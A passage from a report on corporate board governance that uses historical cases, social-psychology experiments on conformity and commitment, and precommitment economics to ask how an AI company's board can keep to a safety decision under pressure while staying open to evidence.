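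Dragas told the meeting that a detailed statement of the board's actions had come too late because of personnel confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements with Sullivan. Before it knew it would need to defend its decision in public, the board had in effect agreed not to do so. Dragas also lost less by giving way than the OpenAI directors who later lost their seats. *UVA Board Meets With Leader Facing Reinstated President* (Lauerman, 2012) reported that her colleagues passed a motion praising her integrity and that within days she had a new term on the board.

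### Market Basket in the summer of 2014

Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of the family-owned New England supermarket chain Market Basket, lost his majority in June 2014, when a relative who had usually supported him sided with his cousins. The cousins installed a new board majority, which fired him. According to a judge's opinion in a later dispute, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the board said that Demoulas had failed to give it information, appear before it or meet its members when asked. Demoulas later admitted in court that he had not provided the information, so at least part of the board's stated reason was true. OpenAI's board made a similar but vaguer complaint in 2023.

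Employees set a deadline of 17 July for Demoulas's return. The two new chief executives replied that the board had the power to rehire him, according to WBUR's *Market Basket workers support Demoulas* (2014). They fired eight of the protest's leaders on 20 July, and about 5,000 workers demonstrated outside headquarters the next day, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder the Market Basket Strike*. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers stopped supplying the 71 stores. Fortune's *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (2014) reports that 68 of the 71 store managers signed a statement refusing to work for anyone but Demoulas. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped the receipts to Market Basket's windows. More than 160 mayors and state legislators backed the boycott, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Top story of 2014* (2014).

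The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% stake to Demoulas and his sisters in a deal that Laster values at $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned as chief executive. The cousins had enough votes to keep him out indefinitely, but their shares lost value every week he was gone. Because of the sale, they never had to say that the dismissal was a mistake.

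Laster also doubts that the revolt was spontaneous. Demoulas denied any involvement. But he had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers could be persuaded to lock the doors if his cousins fired him, so he had apparently considered a walkout before the board had to.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. About a month later she received the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative from Germany. She recalled in the Los Angeles Times (2015) that her supervisors gave her the application because she was the newest reviewer and they expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

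The deadline favoured the company, because the law allowed the drug to go on sale if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. The agency had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). To refuse the application outright, Kelsey would have had to prove that thalidomide was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, and she had no data to show that.

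At the end of the 60 days, Kelsey told Merrell that its evidence was inadequate and asked for better, rather than refusing the application. The company could not sell the drug while its application was incomplete, and each new submission started another 60 days. Kelsey could therefore keep the drug off the market without proving that it was harmful, as long as she answered each submission on time. Thiokol's managers were in the opposite position in 1986, when they believed they had to prove that the launch would fail.

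Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, was annoyed because every delay meant lost profit. The dispute sharpened on 25 May 1961, when Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell apparently knew of evidence that the drug damaged nerves and had not disclosed it frankly. Kelsey recalled in a memoir, quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), that Murray thought the letter "slightly libelous". FDA colleagues in chemistry and pharmacology had also raised concerns, and Merrell had no other agency to apply to.

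The decisive evidence came from abroad. On 29 November 1961 the German manufacturer told Merrell it was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors suspected of severely injuring embryos. Murray telephoned the FDA the next day, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. By then thousands of families had suffered, most of them in Europe. Some American women had also taken the drug, because Merrell had distributed it for trials.

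John Swann, the FDA's historian, told The World (2013) that "The law did work in this case". It worked because Kelsey used it skilfully. The same deadline could let a drug through if the reviewer was overworked or less stubborn. In November 1960 she didn't necessarily think thalidomide was dangerous, only that Merrell had not shown it to be safe. Her decision held on that ground for a year, and she was fortunate that this gave doctors elsewhere time to discover that the drug caused severe birth defects.

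### The Federal Reserve after October 1979

On 6 October 1979 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, persuaded his colleagues on its monetary policy committee to take responsibility for controlling inflation and to do it by limiting the growth of the money supply (Kliesen and Wheelock, 2020, *Managing a New Policy Framework*). Interest rates became volatile and at times extremely high. The rate at which banks lend to one another overnight reached a record 20% in late 1980, according to Federal Reserve History's *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures*. Two recessions followed, and unemployment passed 10% in 1982.

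Many people blamed Volcker personally. Home builders mailed him pieces of timber, car dealers sent coffins and farmers protested at the Federal Reserve's headquarters. A congressman called for his impeachment, according to KUNC's *How Former Fed Chairman Paul Volcker Tamed Inflation* (2015). But none of these people could switch to another central bank. Members of the Federal Reserve's board had 14-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause.

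Volcker had warned the public soon after the October meeting, telling ABC News that "some difficult adjustments may lie ahead". But when a reporter asked how much unemployment he would accept, he gave no figure and said there was no choice but to deal with inflation. The committee made no binding promise and could have changed its policy at any meeting, although the episode later became a favourite example in economists' theories of precommitment.

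Legal independence can't be the whole explanation, because the Federal Reserve already had it when it failed to control inflation in 1969, 1973 and 1974. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* uses the committee's minutes and transcripts, and its chairmen's speeches, to argue that the later attempt succeeded because political constraints had eased. On this account, the committee could knowingly risk a recession after 1979. The builders and farmers were furious but could not overrule the committee, and the politicians who might have tried were apparently more willing than before to tolerate the pain. If that is right, the committee was under less effective pressure than the coffins suggest.

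The policy did achieve its purpose. The San Francisco Fed's *October 6, 1979* (2004) credits it with bringing inflation under control and beginning two decades of general economic stability. A central bank is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but the fall in inflation is not in dispute.

### What separates the decisions that held

| Decision | Who could leave | Did law protect the decider? | How specific were the reasons? | How fast did harm from holding appear? | Outcome |
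|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol, 1986 | NASA, its customer | No | An exact temperature limit, but no estimate of the risk | Overnight: a delayed launch | Gave way in about two hours |
| University of Virginia, 2012 | Staff and donors | Partly: the board had the power, but its members needed reappointment | Almost none at first | Within days | Gave way after 16 days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Staff, suppliers and customers | Partly: the owners had the votes, but could lose their money | Named failures to inform and meet the board | Within days | Gave way after about two months |
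| Kelsey, 1960–62 | No one who mattered: Merrell needed the FDA | Yes, if she met each deadline | Gaps in the evidence, later nerve damage | Slowly, mostly as Merrell's lost sales | Held |
| Federal Reserve, 1979–82 | Almost no one | Yes | General: inflation had to fall | Within months, across the country | Held |

Having specific reasons does not explain why some decisions held and others did not. Thiokol's engineers could name a temperature, and Market Basket's board could list what its chief executive had refused to do, while Volcker spoke mostly in generalities. The speed of the harm is a slightly better guide, but the Federal Reserve held even though the damage was quick and enormous.

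In the two cases where the decision held, opponents could not escape it by leaving. In the other three, the decision-makers depended on people who could stop cooperating. At Market Basket and the University of Virginia, as at OpenAI, these included the staff who would have to work under a new leader. An AI company's board is in much the same position, since its researchers and customers can go to competitors.

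However, these five cases cannot show that this is the reason. Kelsey and the Federal Reserve's committee were also the only public regulators of the five and the only deciders with strong legal protection, so we cannot separate the effects of exit, law and public office. The pattern could also be due to chance. If a feature has no bearing on the outcome and each case has a 50% chance of having it, it will still divide the three failures perfectly from the two successes, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. Anyone who checked ten such unrelated features would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

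The five cases are also a biased sample because they all became famous. Kelsey is considered a hero because thalidomide was dangerous. A reviewer who held out for a year against a safe and useful drug would have been just as firm, but would be forgotten or remembered as a bureaucrat. Boards that hold quietly also rarely make the news. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often such decisions hold, or how often holding is wise.

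### Market Basket fires the same man again

Comparing an institution with itself at different times is more informative. Market Basket's directors fired Demoulas in 2014 and again in 2025, for similar reasons, and only the second dismissal has held.

By then his three sisters together owned about 61% of the company. Over several years they had put three independent directors on its five-member board. In August 2024 these directors gave Demoulas five written requests, including budgets, a say over large projects and the chance to hear from other managers. According to Laster, he made no real progress on any of them.

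The directors began preparing for Demoulas's dismissal in January 2025, about eight months before it happened. One asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve, and two asked a recently retired manager whether the staff would walk out. In the spring the directors heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded Demoulas's remaining ally on the board. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with the lieutenants and relatives they thought were working with him, while a law firm investigated.

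Demoulas's supporters attacked the directors anyway. They published the directors' contact details, and the directors received death threats. A newspaper column called for a customer boycott. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees, until the company obtained a court order against them. Meanwhile, other executives ran the stores. The law firm interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees, and reported that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for a walkout. After mediation failed, the directors fired him on 9 September and asked a Delaware court to confirm that they had acted validly. NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026) reported that the court upheld the dismissal in April 2026. Laster found that the company had performed well without Demoulas.

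The directors had done several things that OpenAI's board had not. They had looked for a successor early, commissioned an investigation before the final decision and forbidden the likely organisers to contact the staff, though two did so anyway. They also had the backing of a much larger majority of the shares than the cousins had in 2014. Any of these might explain the result, but the employees may also have changed, and there may not have been much of a revolt to defeat. Thomas Kochan, who studies work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in GBH's *Firing of Market Basket CEO worries loyal customers* (2025) that he would be "very surprised" by another revolt like that of 2014, because such protests are very hard to pull off. The retired manager also doubted that there would be a walkout.

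The same preparations could also protect a bad decision. Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith, not that firing a successful chief executive was wise, and the directors had suspended people partly because of rumours they had not verified. An AI company's board that copied them might also suspend safety researchers whose judgment it needs, since these researchers may be among the employees most able to organise a protest. A board that suspends them, or keeps them out of its discussions, is less likely to find out that it has made a mistake.

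## What do experiments show about groups that hold firm, give way or persist too long?

Market Basket's two dismissals differed in too many ways to tell which difference decided the result. An experimenter can change one condition and keep the others constant, though the participants are usually students with little to lose. Psychologists have used such experiments since the 1950s to study when people abandon a judgement they have good reason to trust, and when they stick to one that has failed.

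### What one ally is worth

Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real participants, each facing a unanimous majority, gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never gave way.

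A small majority was enough to sway participants. They erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents, even up to 15, made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than size. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. When that person instead disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off, participants erred only 9% of the time. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, concludes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity.

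Asch also tried taking the ally away. While an ally answered correctly for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 participants stayed fully independent. When the ally then began siding with the majority, errors rose to about the level Asch had seen in people who never had an ally. When the ally instead left for an appointment, errors rose less. A director who resigns may weaken the other directors' resolve less than one who stays and changes sides, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, although judging lines is very different from dismissing a chief executive.

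When a board makes an unpopular safety decision, the majority opposed to it is mostly outside the board, and directors can help one another resist pressure from staff and investors. But if one director begins to suspect that the decision was a mistake, the other directors become a unanimous majority, which can make it harder for that director to dissent.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each of whom sat with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, close to Asch's figure. They also asked yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. In some groups the confederates all answered yes, and in others they all answered no. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across five such questions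 the average difference was 38 percentage points. Opinions on a board may be harder to shift, because directors have probably thought more about their own company than students have about the powers of Swiss trade unions.

Franzen and Mader paid about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer about the lines. Those participants still had an error rate of 25%, so payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. Larger rewards might do more, but earlier results suggest that the effect depends on how hard the question is. In an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Baron's study had only 90 participants, too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense because someone who will earn money for a correct answer, and can't work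 it out alone, has a good reason to copy the others. Safety questions are usually closer to the hard task, so a financial stake in being right might make a non-technical director more deferential.

Boards may also find it difficult to recruit people who are immune to group pressure. Franzen and Mader measured their participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to resisting the group, and they want that finding repeated before anyone relies on it.

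### Writing a judgement down first

Some of Asch's participants said they went along with the majority because they decided that they themselves must be wrong. Others said they still suspected the majority was mistaken but did not want to stand out. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard called the first kind of influence informational, because a person treats what others say as evidence, and the second normative, because a person does what others expect. A director might change sides because a colleague knows more about the model, which is informational influence, or to avoid a colleague's contempt, which is normative influence.

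In an experiment with 101 New York University students, Deutsch and Gerard tested ways to weaken normative influence. Some students sat with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Some participants wrote down their own answers before learning the others'. The table shows how often, on average, participants followed the majority into error out of 24 opportunities.

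| What participants did with their first judgement | Errors, face to face | Errors, behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it in their heads | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on a pad and erased it after each round | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on unsigned paper, which they later threw away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on paper, signed it and handed it in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing a judgement on paper cut the errors by at least 60%, whether or not anyone else would read it. Signing the paper did not reduce errors further. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that participants treated any permanent mark as public, which would explain why the erasable pad worked less well. A board could copy the procedure with little effort or expense by having each director write down a view, with reasons, before the chief executive speaks or anyone calls for a show of hands.

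In the same experiment, Deutsch and Gerard told some participants behind partitions that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate of 20 teams would win theatre tickets. Although the prize was for accuracy, these participants averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as those without a team. Nearly half of them mentioned feeling obligated to their teammates. Directors usually have far stronger ties to one another than these participants, who were strangers.

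Giving way also seemed to become a habit. Half the rounds were harder because the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered. Participants who began with these rounds made more errors on average over the whole experiment than those who began with the easier ones (5.71 against 4.12). NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's seals may have had a similar effect.

Commitment made these participants more accurate because they could see the lines, so their first judgements were nearly always right. But a board often has to commit before anyone in the room has seen all the relevant facts.

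### When nobody has the whole picture

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a task that they expected groups to fail even though the members together had all the information they needed. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a version in which groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

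The experimenters told every student all three of the best candidate's bad points but only one of the seven good points. They divided the other six among the three students, so each knew three good points and three bad ones. Every student knew all four of each weaker candidate's good points but only two of the six bad ones. The three weaker candidates therefore looked better to each student. In a trial run, 87% of people with the full list chose the best candidate, but only 11% of people with a partial list did.

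In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, 83% of groups chose correctly when every member had all the information. Only 18% did when the information was scattered among members, although they could have solved the problem by pooling what they knew. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks. It found that groups tended to decide better when they pooled more of the facts that only one member knew, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

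Groups fail to pool what they know partly because any of the three students can mention a fact they all know, but only one can mention a fact that she alone knows. Members also tend to bring up facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. A group may then vote on its first impressions without looking for information it lacks. In one of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups, the three students discovered that they agreed and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

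Evidence about a dangerous model is likely to be scattered in a similar way. A safety researcher may know about one worrying test, an engineer about a shortcut taken in another, and a lawyer about a customer's warning. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied heavily on Sutskever's memo, which was largely second-hand.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues sorted students into groups of three according to the candidate each preferred before the discussion. When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When members favoured different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly, and when one member favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 (62%) did. Groups that disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts rather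 than 54%.

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong, because it made the students look more closely. But more than a third of the groups with a member who was right from the start still chose wrongly. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in a similar experiment in 1985, when 12% of divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of united ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed their experiment more tightly, though they could not assign students to groups entirely at random. They also gave the students help that directors seldom get, by telling them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them had some unique information.

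A united board might ask someone to play devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant read a case about compensation and learned that two others also favoured a low payment, while a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was his sincere opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked him to argue it. The arguments were identical in both cases because the experimenters had written them in advance.

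Participants who heard the assigned advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view, while those who heard a real dissenter thought in more varied ways. In a later experiment, Nemeth's team compared the solutions people proposed after hearing each kind of dissent, and sincere dissent again did better. One reason may be that listeners can hope to persuade a real opponent, or fear being persuaded, but know that someone playing a role will stick to it whatever they say.

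Assigned dissent still has some value. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. In another they cite, each member had to argue for a different candidate, which brought out more of the facts scattered among them but did not improve the decision. A board with no sincere sceptic could reasonably appoint a devil's advocate, but it would probably learn more by inviting someone who actually disagrees, such as the researcher who objected to the test results.

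The order of discussion also matters. Nicholson and colleagues report that in one hidden-profile experiment, 40% of groups that shared facts before preferences chose correctly, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Groups left to themselves tend to start with preferences. In 14 of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues examined closely, each student began by announcing a choice. Directors can still follow Deutsch and Gerard's advice to write a judgement down, so long as they keep their notes to themselves until everyone has shared what they know. But writing may make them more attached to that first view, so it would be safer to write again after sharing the facts and before anyone votes.

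### Closeness may not be the problem

In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of highly cohesive groups can want consensus so much that they stop examining the alternatives. He called this groupthink and blamed it for many bad decisions, including American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. If Janis was right, a board of close friends should be wary when everyone agrees.

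The word "groupthink" is now far better established than the theory behind it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed historical case studies and laboratory tests and found a small but growing body of research. He credited the theory with considerable value in prompting research, which is a weaker claim than saying that tests had confirmed it. In an earlier study of the Challenger launch, he and a colleague coded 88 relevant statements from the Rogers Commission's report and found little sign of three conditions that, in the theory, lead to groupthink: a cohesive group, a leader who is not impartial and members with similar backgrounds.

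Other reviewers were harsher. In 1998 Aldag and Sally Fuller described the previous quarter century as "virtually devoid of support" for groupthink. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model and found that researchers had adequately tested only a few, with mixed results.

The hidden-profile experiments offer a simpler explanation for some of the same failures. The students studied by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had only just joined their groups, and nothing suggests that they were close. Yet groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference nearly always failed. A board of near-strangers could fail in the same way, so appointing directors who are less friendly with one another would not help much unless they also brought different information or opinions.

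### Persisting with a failed choice

People can also persist too long, a danger known as escalation of commitment. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in a 1976 experiment called *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played a financial executive with research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. All of them were then shown that the division had done either well or badly, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

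Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. Those who had inherited a failing division gave it about $9 million, and so did those whose own choice had succeeded. Students invested more only when they had made the choice themselves and it had failed, which suggests that they were trying to prove they had been right.

Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the many later studies of escalation in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that people tended to persist more when they were responsible for the original decision or when more money had already been spent. At an AI company, both factors would apply most strongly to the executives who started an expensive training run, so those executives may be the wrong people to decide whether to stop it. But both would also apply to directors who had publicly withheld a model at great cost and then received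 evidence that it was harmless.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw again gave business students a losing investment and compared several ways of reducing their commitment to it. One of the more effective was to tell the students that others would judge them by how they made the decision rather than by how it turned out. Another was to set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course. This is close to what this report calls a reopening condition. Making failure less threatening to the students also helped.

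Judging people by their process suits safety decisions especially well, because the outcome often reveals little. If a board withholds a dangerous model and nothing bad happens, critics can say releasing it would have done no harm. A reviewer could still ask whether the directors heard from the people who ran the tests, and what evidence would have changed their minds. But accountability doesn't improve every part of a decision. Nicholson and colleagues cite an earlier hidden-profile experiment in which holding groups accountable to an outside audience improved neither information sharing nor the final choice.

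### When should a board make its mind harder to change?

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with signed judgements and Staw's with failing investments both show that people who have committed themselves to a judgement are less likely to change it, whether they face a hostile majority or good evidence. A public commitment will therefore help a board keep to a sound decision under pressure, but it will also make a mistaken decision harder to correct.

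Let *q* be the probability that a board's decision is right. Let *a* be the probability that it later abandons a right decision, and *b* the probability that it later abandons a wrong one. The probability that it ends up in the right place is

q·(1 − a) + (1 − q)·b.

Commitment makes a board less likely to abandon a right decision (*a*) and less likely to correct a wrong one (*b*). Suppose it cuts *a* from 30% to 10% and *b* from 60% to 20%. If the board's first decisions are right 80% of the time, commitment raises its chance of ending up right from 68% to 76%. If its first decisions are right only half the time, commitment lowers that chance from 65% to 55%. With these invented numbers, commitment helps only if the first decision is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

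This calculation treats wrongly abandoning a decision and wrongly keeping it as equally harmful, which may not be true of safety decisions. If wrongly abandoning one would do five times as much harm, the break-even point falls from 67% to about 29%. Directors who fear a catastrophe can therefore have good reason to bind themselves to a decision that is probably mistaken. Opponents who reject the fivefold estimate but accept every other figure could conclude that the board is being reckless with the company.

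The ideal procedure would lower *a* without lowering *b*, which is difficult. Nicholson and colleagues studied the premortem, an exercise in which a group imagines that its decision has failed and lists the reasons. In their main experiment, 10 of 33 groups that had chosen the wrong job candidate switched to the right one after the exercise. None of the 26 comparison groups, which did a word task instead, made that switch.

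That looks like an excellent way to raise *b*, but the analysis left out groups that had been right from the start, so it could not show whether the exercise also raised *a*. It may well have done so in a first study, which had no comparison group. After the premortem, 11 of 25 wrong groups changed to the right candidate, but 18 of 31 right groups changed to a wrong one, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. Imagining failure seems to have made the students doubt whatever they had chosen. A board might benefit from this exercise before it announces a decision, but repeating it during a staff revolt could make the board doubt a sound one.

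### Do directors behave like students?

Students in these experiments typically spent an hour or two with people they might never see again. Directors have more experience, can take legal advice and often have weeks to think. They also have a duty to use their own judgement. Some of Asch's independent participants came to believe the majority was right, but kept reporting what they saw because they thought that was their job. A director who takes the duty of care seriously might do the same.

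On the other hand, a student who annoys a room of strangers in an experiment loses almost nothing. To study what directors stand to lose, James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors and chief executives at large American companies for *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003). Directors who had taken part in changes that reduced management's power, such as dismissing the chief executive or separating that job from the chair's, were more likely to experience what Westphal and Khanna call social distancing on the other boards where they sat. For instance, colleagues left them out of informal meetings or didn't ask for their opinion. Directors who had experienced this were then less likely to support similar changes elsewhere.

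A survey cannot establish cause as firmly as an experiment. For example, abrasive people may be more likely both to challenge managers and to be left out of dinners. The companies were also mostly conventional, and the findings are more than 20 years old. Still, the punishment came from boards that the disputed change had not affected, so a quarrel over that change does not easily explain it. This suggests that protecting a director's seat on one board would not remove the pressure, because much of the punishment can come from elsewhere.

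Newer experiments haven't tested directors either. Franzen and Mader recruited their participants on a university campus, and Nicholson and colleagues used undergraduates in England and Portugal. Franzen and Mader caution that the pressure may differ among people who know one another. It could be stronger, because a friend's disapproval hurts more, or weaker, because friends may find it easier to disagree. Westphal and Khanna's study of directors gives some reason to expect stronger pressure, at least when the disagreement threatens the people in charge.

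## Can a board bind itself in advance and still respond to evidence?

A commitment holds a board to its bad decisions as well as its good ones. Directors would prefer a commitment they can change in response to evidence but not threats, and other fields have tried to design similar ones. Since 1991, American law has required bank regulators to act when a bank crosses preset thresholds. Many clinical trials have a committee that checks the results as they come in, with rules agreed beforehand for stopping early.

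### Tying one's own hands

A precommitment is a step that makes a decision impossible, slower or harder to reverse later. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took his standard example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he knows his judgement will fail when he hears it. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release.

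The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how a commitment affects an opponent. In a 1956 essay, he imagined a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anyone else. Normally they would haggle over a price in between. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller's best option is then to accept $16,000. The buyer has gained by making one of his options worse. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller has made a similar bet against selling that low, there may be no sale.

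A board that expects a staff revolt has both kinds of reason to bind itself. Its directors may doubt their own resolve, as Ulysses did. They may also want to discourage the revolt, since employees have less reason to sign a letter if they believe the board cannot give in. In the coordination model of OpenAI's staff letter, a believable commitment lowers *p*, each employee's estimate of the letter's chance of success.

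Elster later became more doubtful about applying the Ulysses story to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who thought that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. A board that binds its successors may be protecting them from temptation, but it may also be imposing its opinions on people who will know more than it does.

### Why January's plan fails in June

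A sensible plan can fail even if nobody's resolve weakens and nobody learns anything new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and says it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for dams and levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when made is no longer preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

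An AI company's board can face the same problem. Suppose that in January it resolves to pause in June if a new model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous capabilities and its safeguards are not ready. Managers can have the safeguards ready by moving engineers off the product, at a cost of 10. If they don't, the board must choose in June between a pause that costs 60 and a release with an expected harm of 40, so it will release the model. The managers can foresee this in January, so they leave the engineers on the product, and the result is an expected harm of 40. If the board could not go back on its resolution, the managers would build the safeguards to avoid a pause, at a cost of 10.

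The directors are not being weak or short-sighted in June, because by then releasing the model really is the better of their two options. The resolution was valuable for what it would make managers do in the spring, and the spring is over. Kydland and Prescott express this with calculus. Let *S* be society's welfare, *x₁* and *x₂* what other people do in the first and second periods, and *π₂* the policy in the second period. A decision-maker who starts afresh in the second period chooses *π₂* so that

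∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the later policy on what people do earlier, multiplied by the value of that change. The two choices agree only if the term is zero, because nobody anticipates the later policy or because what people do in anticipation doesn't matter.

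The June board might also change its mind because the cost of a pause is immediate and the harm is distant, which is closer to Ulysses's problem. Or it might do so because new tests show that the model is harmless, which is not time inconsistency. A rule strict enough to prevent the first kind of change can easily prevent the second too.

Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow simple rules, so that everyone could see when they broke one. They also wanted the rules to be slow and difficult to change except in an emergency, and suggested that new ones might take effect only after two years.

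### How strict should a commitment be?

Another remedy is to choose the decision-maker rather than the rule. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker keeps inflation lower but lets employment vary too much after a large supply shock, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil. The ideal appointee therefore places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

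The January resolution example shows the same trade-off. Suppose the directors count expected harm at *w* times its true value. They will pause in June if 40*w* is greater than 60, so any *w* above 1.5 makes the resolution believable and gets the safeguards built. Now suppose the safeguards run late despite the managers' efforts, and a rival has already released a similar model, which cuts the expected harm of releasing to 20. A pause costing 60 would then be a mistake, but the directors would still pause if *w* were above 3. Directors with a *w* between 1.5 and 3 get both cases right. A rule to pause whatever happens is equivalent to an infinite *w*.

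No one can measure a director's *w*, but the result supports appointing directors who are more cautious than the company would like and can still say what would persuade them to release a model.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) models a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public cannot check. A strict rule keeps the bank from using that knowledge, but a loose one lets it claim special knowledge whenever it is tempted to inflate. In the model, the best rule is a cap on inflation that leaves the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap should be tighter if the temptation is stronger or the bank's private knowledge matters less. An AI company could similarly cap the risk its board may accept, while leaving the board free to be more cautious.

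### What happens when people bind themselves

Experiments on commitment devices have mostly involved individuals. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 customers of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a balance that the customer had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, but 202 people (28.4%) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers assigned to receive the offer, including the majority who turned it down, than in the control group. The difference was small in money terms, about 411 pesos ($8) per person.

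The account allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. Customers had to show a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Six months into the project, nobody had used these exceptions. An emergency exception does not have to undermine a commitment, at least when someone else checks the evidence.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract that the same bank later offered to smokers. Those who signed deposited their own money for six months and lost it to charity if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% of smokers offered the contract signed it, but those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. In a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake, the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7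 points, an increase of more than a third over the control group's quit rate.

However, 66% of those who signed the contract failed to quit, and they had deposited less than those who succeeded. In another Philippine experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, savers chose their own penalty for missing a deposit. Of these savers, 55% defaulted, possibly because they had set the penalty too low to change their behaviour.

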